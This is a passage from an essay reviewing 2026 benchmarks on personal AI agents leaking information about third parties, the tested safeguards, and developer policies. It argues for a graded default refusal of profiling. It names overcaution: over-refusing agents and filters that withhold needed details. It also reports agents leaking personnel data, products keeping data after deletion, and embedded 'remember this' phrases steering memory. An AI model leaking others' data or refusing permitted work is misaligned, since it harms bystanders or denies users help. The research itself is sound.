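Hussain and colleagues tested the first two abilities with IDP-Bench, which they released in June 2026. Each of its 97 invented scenarios describes someone who could share material about several people, such as a group photo, a contact list or meeting notes. The researchers asked eight open models nine questions about each scenario, in five wordings, and had two of the larger models grade the answers.

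Six of the eight models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people. The models were worse at naming the others affected. Seven scored below 74%, and the best reached about 80%. In judging whether sharing would be appropriate, five models scored below 77%, while the two largest Qwen models scored between 91% and 96%.

The scores on appropriateness are hard to interpret because the right answer is always "no". A program that refused every request would get full marks, but it would also stop Ana from sending Ben's address to a friend who wants to post him a birthday card. The right answer on shared ownership is likewise always "yes". The results on naming the people affected are more informative because no single answer is always right. The two Qwen models that did so well on appropriateness named those people correctly only 61% to 73% of the time, so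 they often reached the right verdict without correctly identifying the people it protected.

All eight models belong to families released in 2024, and current ones would probably give much better answers. But better answers would not guarantee better actions, which Hussain and colleagues did not test. In PrivacyLens, an earlier benchmark they cite, a model's answers to questions about privacy did not reliably predict what it did when carrying out instructions.

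### What agents disclose

Behavioral tests give an agent a task, some tools and a store of information, only part of which belongs in the result. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) has 125 office tasks of this kind, such as reporting to a manager or writing to an outside partner. In each task, the agent could find four items that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not see. The nine models tested disclosed at least one forbidden item in 15.8% to 50.87% of tasks, depending on the model.

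Much of the information at risk in CI-Work belonged to the employer, such as contracts, budgets and source code, but personnel files and customer records concerned third parties. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate but passed on only 53% of what recipients needed. GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled when the user listed places to look without first separating out the sensitive material, as a busy person might.

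*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 more recent agents on 117 everyday requests in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. Twelve agents leaked something in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although both completed most of the tasks. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8%, but it refused 42% of the requests and leaked in about a third of those it attempted.

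Most of the data in these scenarios was the user's own, but some was about other people. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three employees into a status update for a colleague.

AgentCIScope, a benchmark by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), comes closer to Ben's situation because the protected facts belong to named participants, who may not be the user. In one task, someone in human resources asks for an update on a job candidate, and the agent sends the hiring manager details from the candidate's background check. Guo and colleagues ran 936 tasks across 11 applications with 12 combinations of model and agent software. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit. The same Claude model leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, so the surrounding software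 also mattered.

The agents protected obviously sensitive numbers much better than ordinary personal details. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card information, 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Ben's page is mostly ordinary details, such as his diet, his holidays and his dislike of weddings.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited commercial products with memory. The researchers gave Gemini 83 personal details about each of two invented users, then prompted it in new sessions to send emails that might draw those details out. Gemini disclosed the detail in 31.9% of attempts, and it disclosed 59 of the 83 details at least once. Jarin and colleagues call this third-party leakage, but the third party is the email's recipient. The details were about the account holder, although they included relatives' names and the mother's maiden name.

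These rates don't measure how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that made stand-in agents leak, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The comparisons between agents are more reliable than the absolute figures. Better models have not eliminated the problem, since GPT-6 Astra, released in September, leaked in 37% to 45% of the AgentCIScope tasks.

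Guo and colleagues also ran every task five times. If each run had been an independent 32.5% chance, Claude Opus 5 would have leaked at least once on

1 − 0.675^5 ≈ 0.86

or 86% of the tasks. The actual figure was 46%, so the agent tended to fail on the same tasks repeatedly. That is fairly good news for developers, because a failure that recurs is easier to find and fix.

The risk of a leak adds up over different tasks. PrivacyBench, by Staab and colleagues, consists of 986 sequences of about six tasks each, with new emails and calendar entries arriving between tasks. In some sequences the sensitive facts concern the user, and in others they concern someone else, such as a volunteer with a history of addiction. Gemini 3.8 Flash avoided a leak in 89.5% of tasks but in only 52.9% of whole sequences, close to the 51% expected if failures on different tasks were independent (0.895^6). A user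 who delegates many different errands should therefore expect some leaks even if the rate per task is low. She may not notice them, since at least 85% of the leaks by ordinary agents in this test occurred on tasks that the agent completed successfully.

A message can also reveal something it never states. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu et al., 2026) gave five recent models a user's stored memories, including records that pointed to a health condition, a religion or money trouble. The models then answered routine messages about hotels, travel and meals, while another model played the recipient and tried to guess the secret.

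When instructed to protect privacy, three of the five models almost never stated the secret. Yet the recipient's three best guesses still included it in 16.2% to 25.2% of cases, after the researchers subtracted lucky guesses. For example, a recipient could infer diabetes from a request for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The data was again the user's own, but Ana's agent could expose Ben in the same way by asking a restaurant for alcohol-free drinks for him.

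These tests score only what an agent discloses to others, so a page on Ben that only Ana sees would pass every one. Another part of the FORGETMENOT audit comes closer to measuring profiling. Jarin and colleagues checked which details each product kept without being asked to remember anything. ChatGPT kept 67 of the 83 details and Claude kept 26, but these were facts about the account holder. The same experiment with facts about a friend would show how readily an agent builds a profile of a third party, and whether it keeps more than the task requires.

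### Instructions and checks before sending

Researchers have built safeguards for only a minority of the problems they have identified. In the scoping review by Chen and colleagues, 32 of the 118 risk instances (27%) had an implemented response, meaning that the study built a mechanism rather than only recommending one. That count does not show how well the mechanisms worked or whether any product uses them.

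The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction to the model. In the table, "useful work" is each study's own measure of how well the agent did its job, so results are best compared within a row, not between rows.

| Safeguard | Model | Rate of leaks | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the recipient and what suits them before writing (Goel and Gurevych) | Average of three | 51.7% → 16.2% | 63.2% → 86.3% |
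| Reason about roles and appropriateness before acting (Fu and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 27.8% → 22.1% | 93.0% → 84.9% |
| Avoid revealing sensitive facts, counting what recipients can infer (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-6.1 Sol | 40.8% → 25.2% | 95.1% → 94.8% |
| General instruction to preserve privacy (Staab and colleagues) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.5% → 13.7% | 97.0% → 96.9% |
| Plan and check each flow before acting (Staab and colleagues) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.5% → 5.0% | 97.0% → 94.2% |

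Results conflict on whether instructions help. Goel and Gurevych found large gains in both privacy and useful work, whereas a general instruction made Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly worse in PrivacyBench. Differences between the tasks may partly explain this. Goel and Gurevych gave the agent all the relevant material at once and asked for a single message, while an agent in PrivacyBench has to search for information over several tasks and can lose track of the instruction. One of Goel and Gurevych's three models also started with a leak rate of 92.4%, so it had a lot of room to improve.

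The wording may also matter, though less than one might hope. On GPT-5, a general warning cut violations about as much as the more elaborate reasoning did, but with the reasoning the agent left out less of what the recipient needed.

Restrictive instructions can make an agent withhold too much, and an outside filter makes this problem far worse. Goel and Gurevych used a separate model to remove inappropriate material from finished messages. Leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages that contained everything they should fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter had no information about the task, so it could not identify the details the recipient needed. For example, a filter on Ana's messages might delete the date of Ben's party from the invitation.

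PrivacyFlow, the planning method in the last row of the table, checks messages in more detail. Before acting, the agent drafts a plan and labels each piece of information with its subject, sensitivity, origin and the reason someone created it. The agent also estimates what each recipient already knows and what they could work out from the new message. It then carries out the plan, revises it, asks the user or refuses. It blocks high-risk disclosures about third parties no matter how useful they would be. Across six models, PrivacyFlow reduced the number of tasks in which the agent leaked information by 53% to 80%.

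With this protection, Gemini 3.8 Flash's planning took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process). Some models also became much less useful. DeepSeek V3.2's average task score fell from 0.902 to 0.716. GPT-5.4 consulted the user in 89% of tasks, and a user who faces that many questions will probably start approving them unread. The questions also go to Ana, so Ben has no say.

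The method also has a drawback for the people it protects. To keep Ben's secrets, the agent has to record which facts are about him, how sensitive they are and who told Ana about them. PrivacyFlow also writes a "background knowledge profile" of each recipient, so a message to a mutual friend requires a note on what that friend knows about Ben. If an agent stored all this, its file on Ben would be more detailed than before and would mark the most damaging facts.

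The agent could discard the labels after each task, but it would have to repeat the slow analysis for each one. The labels can also be wrong. For example, an agent that confuses Ana's two Bens would protect the wrong man's information. When Staab and colleagues examined 200 of the remaining failures, they traced 63% to the step in which the agent plans its actions and labels the data.

### Filtering bystanders' speech

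A microphone picks up people who are not part of the conversation. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether audio models can ignore them. This is one of the few tests in which the person at risk is always a third party. The test set, part of the SH-Bench benchmark, has 200 recordings of a main speaker with a bystander in the background. For half of them, pairs of recruited speakers read scripts set in places such as a café, a gym or a waiting room, and the researchers made the other half by mixing recordings of meetings.

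Each recording comes with five questions about the main speaker and five about the bystander, all with "I don't know" as a possible answer. When told to listen only to the main speaker, a model should choose that answer for every question about the bystander. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 59.2% of the time, and Step-Audio-2-mini, a small open model, did so only 31.5% of the time.

Zhan and colleagues then trained two open models on another 3,768 recordings, pairing each question with one instruction to answer it and another to decline if it concerned the bystander. Step-Audio-2-mini's score rose from 31.5% to 96.1%, and its accuracy about the main speaker did not fall. Qwen2.5-Omni's score rose from 47.6% to 93.8%, but its accuracy about the main speaker fell by about three percentage points. Few safeguards tested so far have had such a large effect with such a small loss.

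The training made Step-Audio-2-mini better at declining to discuss background speech, but as a side effect it also made the model better at understanding that speech. Without the instruction to ignore bystanders, it answered 81.0% of questions about them correctly, up from 54.7% before training. Whoever writes the instructions decides whether the model answers such questions or declines them, and for a commercial device that is usually the provider.

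A bystander's words stay in the recording even when the model declines to answer questions about them. Without the "I don't know" option, the trained Qwen model chose the right answer about the bystander 55.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A device that discarded background speech before storing or transcribing it would protect bystanders more fully.

The training also assumes a single main speaker. At Ana's dinner with Ben, the method could protect the couple at the next table, but neither way of classifying Ben works well. If the agent treats him as a bystander, its notes will include only Ana's half of the conversation. If it treats him as a main speaker, the method doesn't protect him, and Zhan and colleagues warn that the model may fail with two main speakers.

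### Limits on what stays in memory

A provider could keep some information out of memory, such as details about other people's health or anything the user has not asked the agent to keep. The FORGETMENOT audit suggests that such limits are easy to bypass by accident. In ordinary chats, Claude stored no identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses. When the simulated user pasted in a document or email containing a phrase such as "remember this" and asked for help with the text, Claude stored half of the identifiers. Across the five products, such phrases raised the average share of details stored from 48.9% to 57.6%.

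This could matter a good deal for an agent with access to a mailbox, because other people's messages often contain such phrases. Ben's "remember Mum's in on the 14th" is addressed to Ana, but her agent may take it as an instruction. Jarin and colleagues also found that protecting identifiers did little to protect information about health, sexuality and painful events, which most people would mind far more about. Stricter limits make the agent less convenient for the user. If it may store nothing about other people's health, it cannot remind Ana to ask about the operation.

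Expiry dates let the agent keep a note for as long as it is useful. It could delete the note about the operation a month after the 14th but keep Ben's birthday. The number of notes the agent holds is roughly the rate at which it writes them multiplied by how long it keeps each one. If it writes one sensitive note about Ben every two weeks and never deletes any, it will have 234 after nine years. With a 30-day limit, it will usually have about two.

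None of these studies measured the effect of an expiry date. The main drawback is that some expired facts turn out to matter later, such as the anniversary of a death. Expiry also leaves the original emails in place.

Setting stored information to expire works only if the product actually deletes it. Jarin and colleagues erased the chat history and stored memories in all five products, waited 48 hours and asked again. Every product still disclosed some of the details. The average disclosure rate was 17.8% for ChatGPT, 15.4% for Replika and 2.1% for Claude. Before deletion, the products could also recall more than appeared in the memory list that users can open, by about 21 percentage points on average.

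Storing each person's information separately would address a different problem. The agent could open Ben's file only for tasks that involve him. This should keep information about his mother's hip out of a message to the other Ben, provided the agent has filed it correctly. Separate files would also make it easy to erase everything about a person at once.

Chen and colleagues favour designs that preserve boundaries between people. Their review describes a case without such boundaries, in which two people ran the same application in separate sessions, but the sessions shared a temporary data store that did not distinguish between them. However, keeping a separate compartment for each of a user's friends is very close to profiling them. Scattered notes would be harder to search and therefore less revealing, but also harder to erase.

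### Local processing, encryption and notice

Running the agent on Ana's own computer or encrypting its memory protects Ben from the provider, but neither would have prevented the leaks in these tests, because the agent itself wrote the messages that gave the information to the wrong person. Jarin and colleagues suggest keeping the most sensitive memories on the user's device and passing on only disguised versions for particular tasks, but they did not test this. Encryption also stops the provider from finding or correcting Ben's page when he asks.

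An agent on a home computer usually has to use a smaller model, and the evidence on how that affects privacy is mixed. In IDP-Bench, a small Qwen model judged appropriateness correctly 60% to 63% of the time, far below the two largest models. But in CI-Work, the smaller versions of GPT-4.1 leaked less than the largest one. Fu and colleagues think this is because the smaller models often missed sensitive details in long documents. The smaller models also missed useful details. Ana might get an agent that leaks less about Ben only because it misses more of what is in his emails.

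Notice has no measured effect in any of these studies. Jarin and colleagues propose that an agent show a short message whenever it stores something, giving the type of information, the purpose and how long the agent will keep it. The message would go to the user, so it might prompt Ana to delete a remark about Ben's winter before the agent added it to his page. She would probably ignore such messages if they were frequent.

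Notifying Ben himself would let him object, but it would reveal that Ana uses an agent. To notify him, the agent would also have to keep his contact details and an up-to-date list of what it holds on him.

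## Whether agents should refuse some profiling by default

Most safeguards that researchers have tested act on information an agent already holds. An agent could also decline to gather the information or to draw conclusions from it. Under a default refusal, the agent declines a kind of profiling unless a stated condition is met.

### What an agent could decline

An agent can decline to search (look up Ben's new partner on the web), to infer (guess what was wrong with Ben last winter), to store (keep the guess on his page) or to pass on (mention it to a mutual friend). A provider can set a different rule for each. For example, an agent might find Ben's old emails whenever Ana asks but keep no notes on them. A rule against inferring is the hardest to enforce, because a language model draws conclusions as it reads. A workable rule would cover only the conclusions that the agent writes down,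 reports or acts on.

Agents also do much of their profiling without being asked. Ana never asked for a page on Ben, so an agent that didn't write one wouldn't be refusing her anything. Arguments about a user's freedom apply mainly to what she asks for, so they are weak objections to limits on what the agent does unprompted.

A fixed ban applies whatever the user says, whereas a default allows exceptions when the user gives a good enough reason. For example, an agent might run a search for a user who says "I'm meeting him alone on Saturday" but not for one who says "I'm curious." A ban is harder to get around by argument and requires little judgment from the model, but it gives the wrong answer in every exceptional case. A default can handle those cases only if the agent accepts the reasons users give.

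The agent can also give a narrower answer. If Ana wants to know everything about Ben's partner because she is cooking for the couple, the agent can check whether Ben has mentioned what his partner eats, or draft a message asking him, and leave out the partner's race results.

### What developers' rules say about private individuals

OpenAI (2025) tells its models to decline requests for a person's private or sensitive details, including details that a web search would find. The rule appears in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. It has "root" status, the highest in the document, so neither users nor companies that build on the models can turn it off. Public figures get less protection.

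In OpenAI's examples, the model tends to give a narrower answer instead of a flat refusal. If a user in Toronto wants the mayor's phone number, the model should give the office line. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile, the model should decline and offer to help contact the mayor through official channels. Another user wants to propose a partnership to a company and asks for its employees' home addresses, social security numbers and card details. The model should withhold these and suggest another way to approach the company.

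An exception in the same document is more relevant to Ana. Models may summarise, translate or classify sensitive material the user has supplied, because a user who already has the material gains little extra power to do harm. Models should also assume that the user had the right to supply it. So a model may summarise Ben's emails if Ana pastes them in. The exception covers only content the user includes directly, so it is less clear whether it extends to a connected mailbox.

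OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organising it around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social norms. Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy of instructions essentially unchanged. The new version puts more emphasis on preventing exposure of private information as a purpose of root-level rules. The 2025 rule has therefore probably survived in substance.

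The revision also added guidance on memory. Under the guidance, as described in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), models should not use or mention context merely because it is available, and should distinguish what the user said from what they inferred. The guidance mentions contextual integrity by name. In its example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when drafting a message to her colleagues. The same reasoning would keep a friend's pregnancy out of the message, but it would not stop the model from remembering it. Cornelißen advises companies to go further and keep third parties' personal data out of memory altogether.

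Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. It published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand the reasons behind their instructions and apply broad principles to new situations, instead of following specific rules mechanically. This approach should help Claude tell a nervous first date from a jealous former partner, but it should also make Claude's behavior harder to predict.

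Anthropic's firmer rules apply to its customers. Its *Usage Policy* (current version dated 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on privacy law violations*) prohibits using its products to compile dossiers in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm someone. It also prohibits building profiles for sale or disclosure without the subjects' knowledge and agreement, if the profiles serve another prohibited use. Neither rule covers a private page that Ana keeps for friendly reasons.

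Other clauses are more relevant to Ben's page. The policy bars monitoring a person's communications or associations without consent, even by analysing data collected earlier. It also bars rating people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent, and inferring their emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Taken literally, these clauses might rule out a note that Ben is unreliable or goes quiet under strain. But the policy makes an exception for tracking that people have agreed to, including in consumer apps "where a user has opted in", and Ana is the user who opted in. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also bars customers from using agents to monitor people's online activities without notice or consent, or to build profiles based on sensitive characteristics.

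Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2, an open model released in 2024, forbids collecting or inferring private or sensitive information about individuals without a legal right to it. Muse's instructions, by contrast, require the agent to profile its user's contacts. TIME found that they also require it to infer goals that users "have not said out loud", which can involve other people, such as a wish to leave a partner.

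Models follow published rules imperfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how models should behave, and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. When OpenAI tested its own models against an earlier Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models complied in roughly 85% to 90% of cases. Both results cover rules of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to how well models follow privacy rules. *Profiling for Pennies* provides more direct evidence, since GPT-4o with web search refused none of the paper's requests to research a person by name.

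### The case for default refusal

The argument for refusing some profiling by default has four premises:

1. Third parties have a claim against some profiling.
2. The user cannot waive that claim for them.
3. They cannot object to profiling they do not know about.
4. The agent can decline at modest cost to the user.

If all four are true, the agent is often the only party that both knows about the profiling and can prevent it, so it should decline unless something outweighs the third party's claim.

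The word "some" in the first premise excludes a good deal of profiling. For example, Ben has no complaint if software summarises his last three emails to Ana, so there is no claim for anyone to waive. When he does have a claim, the second premise follows from the argument that Ana's permission does not count as his.

In the third premise, secrecy explains why someone else has to act on a claim that Ben already has, since he cannot complain about a page he has never heard of. A critic could object that Ben does not know what is in Ana's diary either, and the diary does not wrong him. That is true, but it does not refute the premise, because Ben's claim does not come from the secrecy.

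The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. A locksmith who asks for proof of address before opening a door costs honest customers a minute and turns away some burglars. Whether an agent's refusal works as well depends on who is asking and what they do next. Let p be the share of requests of some kind that would lead to serious harm, H the size of that harm, B the benefit of an honest request, and s the share of harmful requests that a refusal would actually stop. Refusing does more good than harm if

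p × s × H > (1 − p) × B

Suppose that 2% of requests for a full report on a private person are harmful, that each harmful request does 100 times as much harm as an honest one does good, and that refusing prevents the harm in 30% of the harmful cases. Refusing 100 requests would then prevent harm equal to the benefit of 60 honest requests but lose the benefit of 98, so the agent should comply. If refusing prevented the harm in 60% of the harmful cases, the harm prevented would equal the benefit of 120 honest requests, and the agent should refuse.

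A narrower answer can do better than either. If it preserves 80% of the benefit to honest users, the loss on the right side falls to about 0.2B. It is then worth giving even if it stops only 30% of the harmful requests, provided it leaves out what the harmful users wanted. These numbers are invented, and there seem to be no good estimates for personal agents. The calculation also omits the smaller wrong that Ben suffers when a well-meaning friend's agent keeps a page on him.

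### The case against it

People are free to remember what they like about their friends and to ask about strangers. If agents become the usual way to do both, an agent that refuses will limit that freedom in practice. Ana would lose little, because she would still have her notebook and a search engine. Nobody is obliged to provide her with a research assistant either. But a woman with a brain injury might rely on her agent to tell her who her friends are and what they last talked about. For her, a rule against storing information about other people would be a serious loss.

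An agent that weighs Ben's interests against Ana's while doing her errands is not wholly loyal to her, and she might stop trusting it with sensitive matters. OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of its approach. But loyal human assistants have limits too. A good secretary keeps her employer's diary but doesn't follow his ex-wife home, while a lawyer may properly collect damaging facts about an opponent. These examples support limits on an agent's methods and purposes, but not a requirement that it be neutral between its user and everyone else.

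Refusing by default would do the most harm to people who need to check someone for their own safety. A woman may want to know whether a man has a record of violence before she meets him, and a tenant may want to know whether the person asking for a deposit really owns the flat. A default that accepts reasons would allow both searches, but a liar can easily give the same reasons. Checks by landlords are harder to judge because an applicant can lose a home over a mistake. Anthropic's policy on high-risk uses, which mentions access to housing, offers another approach, in which a qualified person stays accountable for the decision and the person affected learns that AI was involved. An applicant who knows about the check can at least dispute a mistake.

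Journalists routinely compile information about people who would object, often without telling them. Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance rules as long as the work does not serve a prohibited purpose. But an agent can't easily tell a reporter from somebody pretending to be one, and asking for a press card would favour staff reporters over freelancers. A default that protects only private individuals avoids many of these conflicts, but not all, because a reporter may be investigating a private individual, such as a youth coach or a small landlord.

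Critics also argue that refusing is futile, since the user can turn to another agent, an open model or a people-search website. But small obstacles stop some people, and another agent would not immediately have access to years of the user's mail. This is a disagreement about s in the formula. A refusal probably stops many people who are idly curious and few who are obsessed, so it is least effective where the potential harm is greatest. That weakens the case for refusal based on stalking but has little effect on the case based on casual intrusion.

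Models are also poor judges of purpose. An agent may not recognise that it is compiling a dossier when it works one small step at a time, as Gemini's 3% refusal rate inside the *Profiling for Pennies* agent suggests. Better written rules might help, but Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers too obvious to teach the model much about difficult cases. Providers could base the default on features the agent can observe, such as the type of information and whether the agent will keep it. The agent would then guess less about motives, but it would also give less weight to purpose, which often determines whether profiling is wrong.

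A final objection is that it is paternalistic for a company to decide these questions. The Model Spec warns that a model which privately decides what someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". That warning concerns the user's own good. An agent that refuses a user's request in order to protect a friend isn't claiming to know what is good for the user, so the refusal is not paternalism in the strict sense. A better objection is that the company lacks the authority to decide, for millions of users, questions of tact that friends have always worked out for themselves. But a company also decides those questions when it has its agent keep a page on every friend. This reply is a good reason for the agent to do less profiling unprompted, but a weaker reason for it to refuse requests.

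### A graded default

An agent could comply with any lawful request, refuse any task that involves profiling a third party, or follow a graded default between these extremes that depends on five features of the request. The graded default is an untested proposal.

| Feature | Makes the agent readier to help | Makes the agent more cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Hobbies, job, taste in food | Health, sexuality, whereabouts |
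| Source | The person told the user | The agent would have to infer it or piece it together |
| Purpose | A specific need, or the other person's good | No stated reason, or signs of hostility |
| Persistence | One answer, with nothing kept | A lasting page or a standing watch |
| Relationship | Friends who confide in each other | Strangers, or someone who has ended contact |

If the features mostly favour helping, the agent does what the user asks. If they are mixed, it gives a narrower answer or keeps the information for a shorter time. If it would have to infer or assemble something sensitive, it declines until the user gives a reason, and then looks only for what that reason requires. When nobody has asked for anything, it stores only information that people have told the user and that she is likely to need.

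The agent would also have two fixed limits. It would not identify strangers from their faces or trace someone who has ended contact with the user.

### Six hard cases

The table shows what each policy would probably do.

| Case | Comply with any lawful request | Refuse all third-party profiling | Graded default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's allergy before dinner | Finds it and keeps it | Refuses | Finds it and keeps it |
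| A mother's operation | Sets a reminder and keeps the note | Refuses | Sets a reminder and later deletes the note |
| A guess at a colleague's pregnancy | Gives its best guess | Refuses | Declines to guess |
| A dossier on an ex-partner | Compiles much of it | Refuses | Won't trace the person, but will organise messages they sent the user |
| A first date's record of violence | Compiles a full report | Refuses | Checks identity and looks for violence |
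| A stranger's face | Names the person if it can | Refuses | Declines to name the person |

Ben has told Ana that a friend of his who is coming to dinner cannot eat nuts. Strict refusal does worst here because it would stop the agent from remembering the allergy, which is health information about someone Ana has never met, and forgetting it could put the guest in hospital. The graded default lets the agent remember it because Ben told Ana so that she would use the information. If the agent orders food from a caterer, it can write that one guest cannot eat nuts and leave out the name.

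An agent that complies with any lawful request would remind Ana about Ben's mother's operation, but it might keep the note for years or add details from the surgeon's report. Refusing would do little to protect the mother's privacy and could make Ana seem uncaring. Under the graded default, the agent keeps only the fact of the operation and its date, and deletes both a month later. If the recovery is slow and Ben stops writing about it, the note disappears just when Ana ought to ask again. The agent could check with Ana before deleting it, but that would mean asking her another question.

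A user notices that a colleague has turned down wine twice and blocked out three mornings in a shared calendar, and asks the agent whether she is pregnant. A compliant agent offers its best guess, which may be wrong, and the user may repeat it. If the user is her manager, the guess could influence a promotion without anyone admitting it. Under the graded default, the agent declines to guess but can still help the manager plan cover for absences in general. Giving the agent a reason for asking would rarely change this, because there is usually a better way to meet the need. For example, a manager worried about chemicals in a laboratory can warn everyone who works there.

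The graded default is too strict if the colleague has already shared the news over lunch. The agent has no record of that conversation, so it may assume the user is guessing and decline to help plan a party. The user can easily explain that the colleague shared the news, but a user who is lying could give the same explanation.

A man asks an agent for his former partner's new address, her workplace and her boyfriend's name. Each search may be lawful by itself, so an agent that complies with any lawful request could find most of this information before anyone recognised the requests as stalking. Under both other policies, the agent would refuse, at least once it knew that she had ended contact.

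A woman who has left a violent man may need a file on him more than any other user does. She might want his threats in date order so that she can apply for a protection order, and strict refusal would prevent the agent from helping her. The graded default lets the agent organise the messages, because he sent them to her, and help her ask a lawyer or the court about anything else. This is still too strict if she needs to know whether he has moved to her neighbourhood. It is also too lax, because a controlling man could have his agent arrange years of his former partner's messages and call them evidence.

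A woman who is about to meet a man from a dating app asks her agent whether he has been violent. Refusing outright could put her in danger, but complying fully would also give her his salary and his mother's address. Under the graded default, the agent checks whether his name, job and photographs belong to the same person, and looks for court records or news reports of violence.

Even so, the result is weaker evidence than she might think. Suppose that 1% of such men have a publicly available record of violence, that the agent finds half of these records, and that it wrongly attributes a namesake's record to 2% of the other men. Out of 10,000 men, it correctly flags 50 and wrongly flags 198, so only about one warning in five is right. Among the 9,752 men it clears, 50 have a record, so a clear result only lowers the chance of a record from 1% to about 0.5%. The agent also can't find violence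 that no court or newspaper recorded. It should therefore show why it thinks a record belongs to this man, and explain how little she can conclude from a clear result.

The same default can also help someone dangerous. A man could claim to have a first date with a woman who has refused to meet him. An agent with access to his messages might notice that the two have made no plans, but it would be checking its own user's story, which raises the loyalty objection again.

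If a user photographs a stranger on a train and asks who it is, an assistant following either cautious policy declines, because the stranger has told the user nothing and has no relationship with them. *ToolSmith* reports that GPT-5 refuses to name even public figures in photographs, which is stricter than the graded default needs to be. An assistant can sometimes give a narrower answer, such as telling a user who suspects a romance scam that a profile picture also appears under other names, without saying who is in it.

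A fixed rule against identifying strangers by their faces still blocks some sympathetic requests. A woman might photograph a man who has followed her home and want his name. The police are better placed to identify him, and a mistaken match could send her after an innocent man. The rule need not prevent an agent from telling a blind user which of her friends has just walked in, because the agent could recognise friends who have agreed to it without being able to identify anyone else.

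### Ways around the default, and who can change it

A user could get around the graded default by splitting a request for a dossier into ten modest questions and asking them over a month. The agent would notice only if it kept a log of what its user had asked about each person. That log would be another record about those people, and it would also reveal a lot about the user.

The default may also be too permissive about confidences. If the agent readily stores whatever people have told its user, Ana could ask it for a long page on Ben based entirely on what he told her in private. Most people would let her write the same things in a diary, but a company may hold the agent's page. For other users, the default is too strict. A daughter caring for a father with dementia needs lasting notes on his health, and the agent should not delete them after a month.

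Both cases depend on whether the user can change the setting. OpenAI's Model Spec distinguishes between root-level rules, which no user can override, and user-level rules, which users can. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules that users set and a separate check before a Dot acts. A provider could let users change how long their agent keeps notes for their own use, but not the limits on tracing people. The daughter could then keep her notes, while a man whose former partner has blocked him could not switch off the rule that protects her.

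Ben can't set a rule in Ana's agent under either arrangement, so the provider would have to check that its defaults protect people like him without wrongly refusing requests from people like Ana. It could test the agent on pairs of requests that differ in only one feature, such as a search about a first date and the same search about someone who has blocked the user. Unlike the appropriateness questions in IDP-Bench, the test should penalise wrongful refusals as well as wrongful help.
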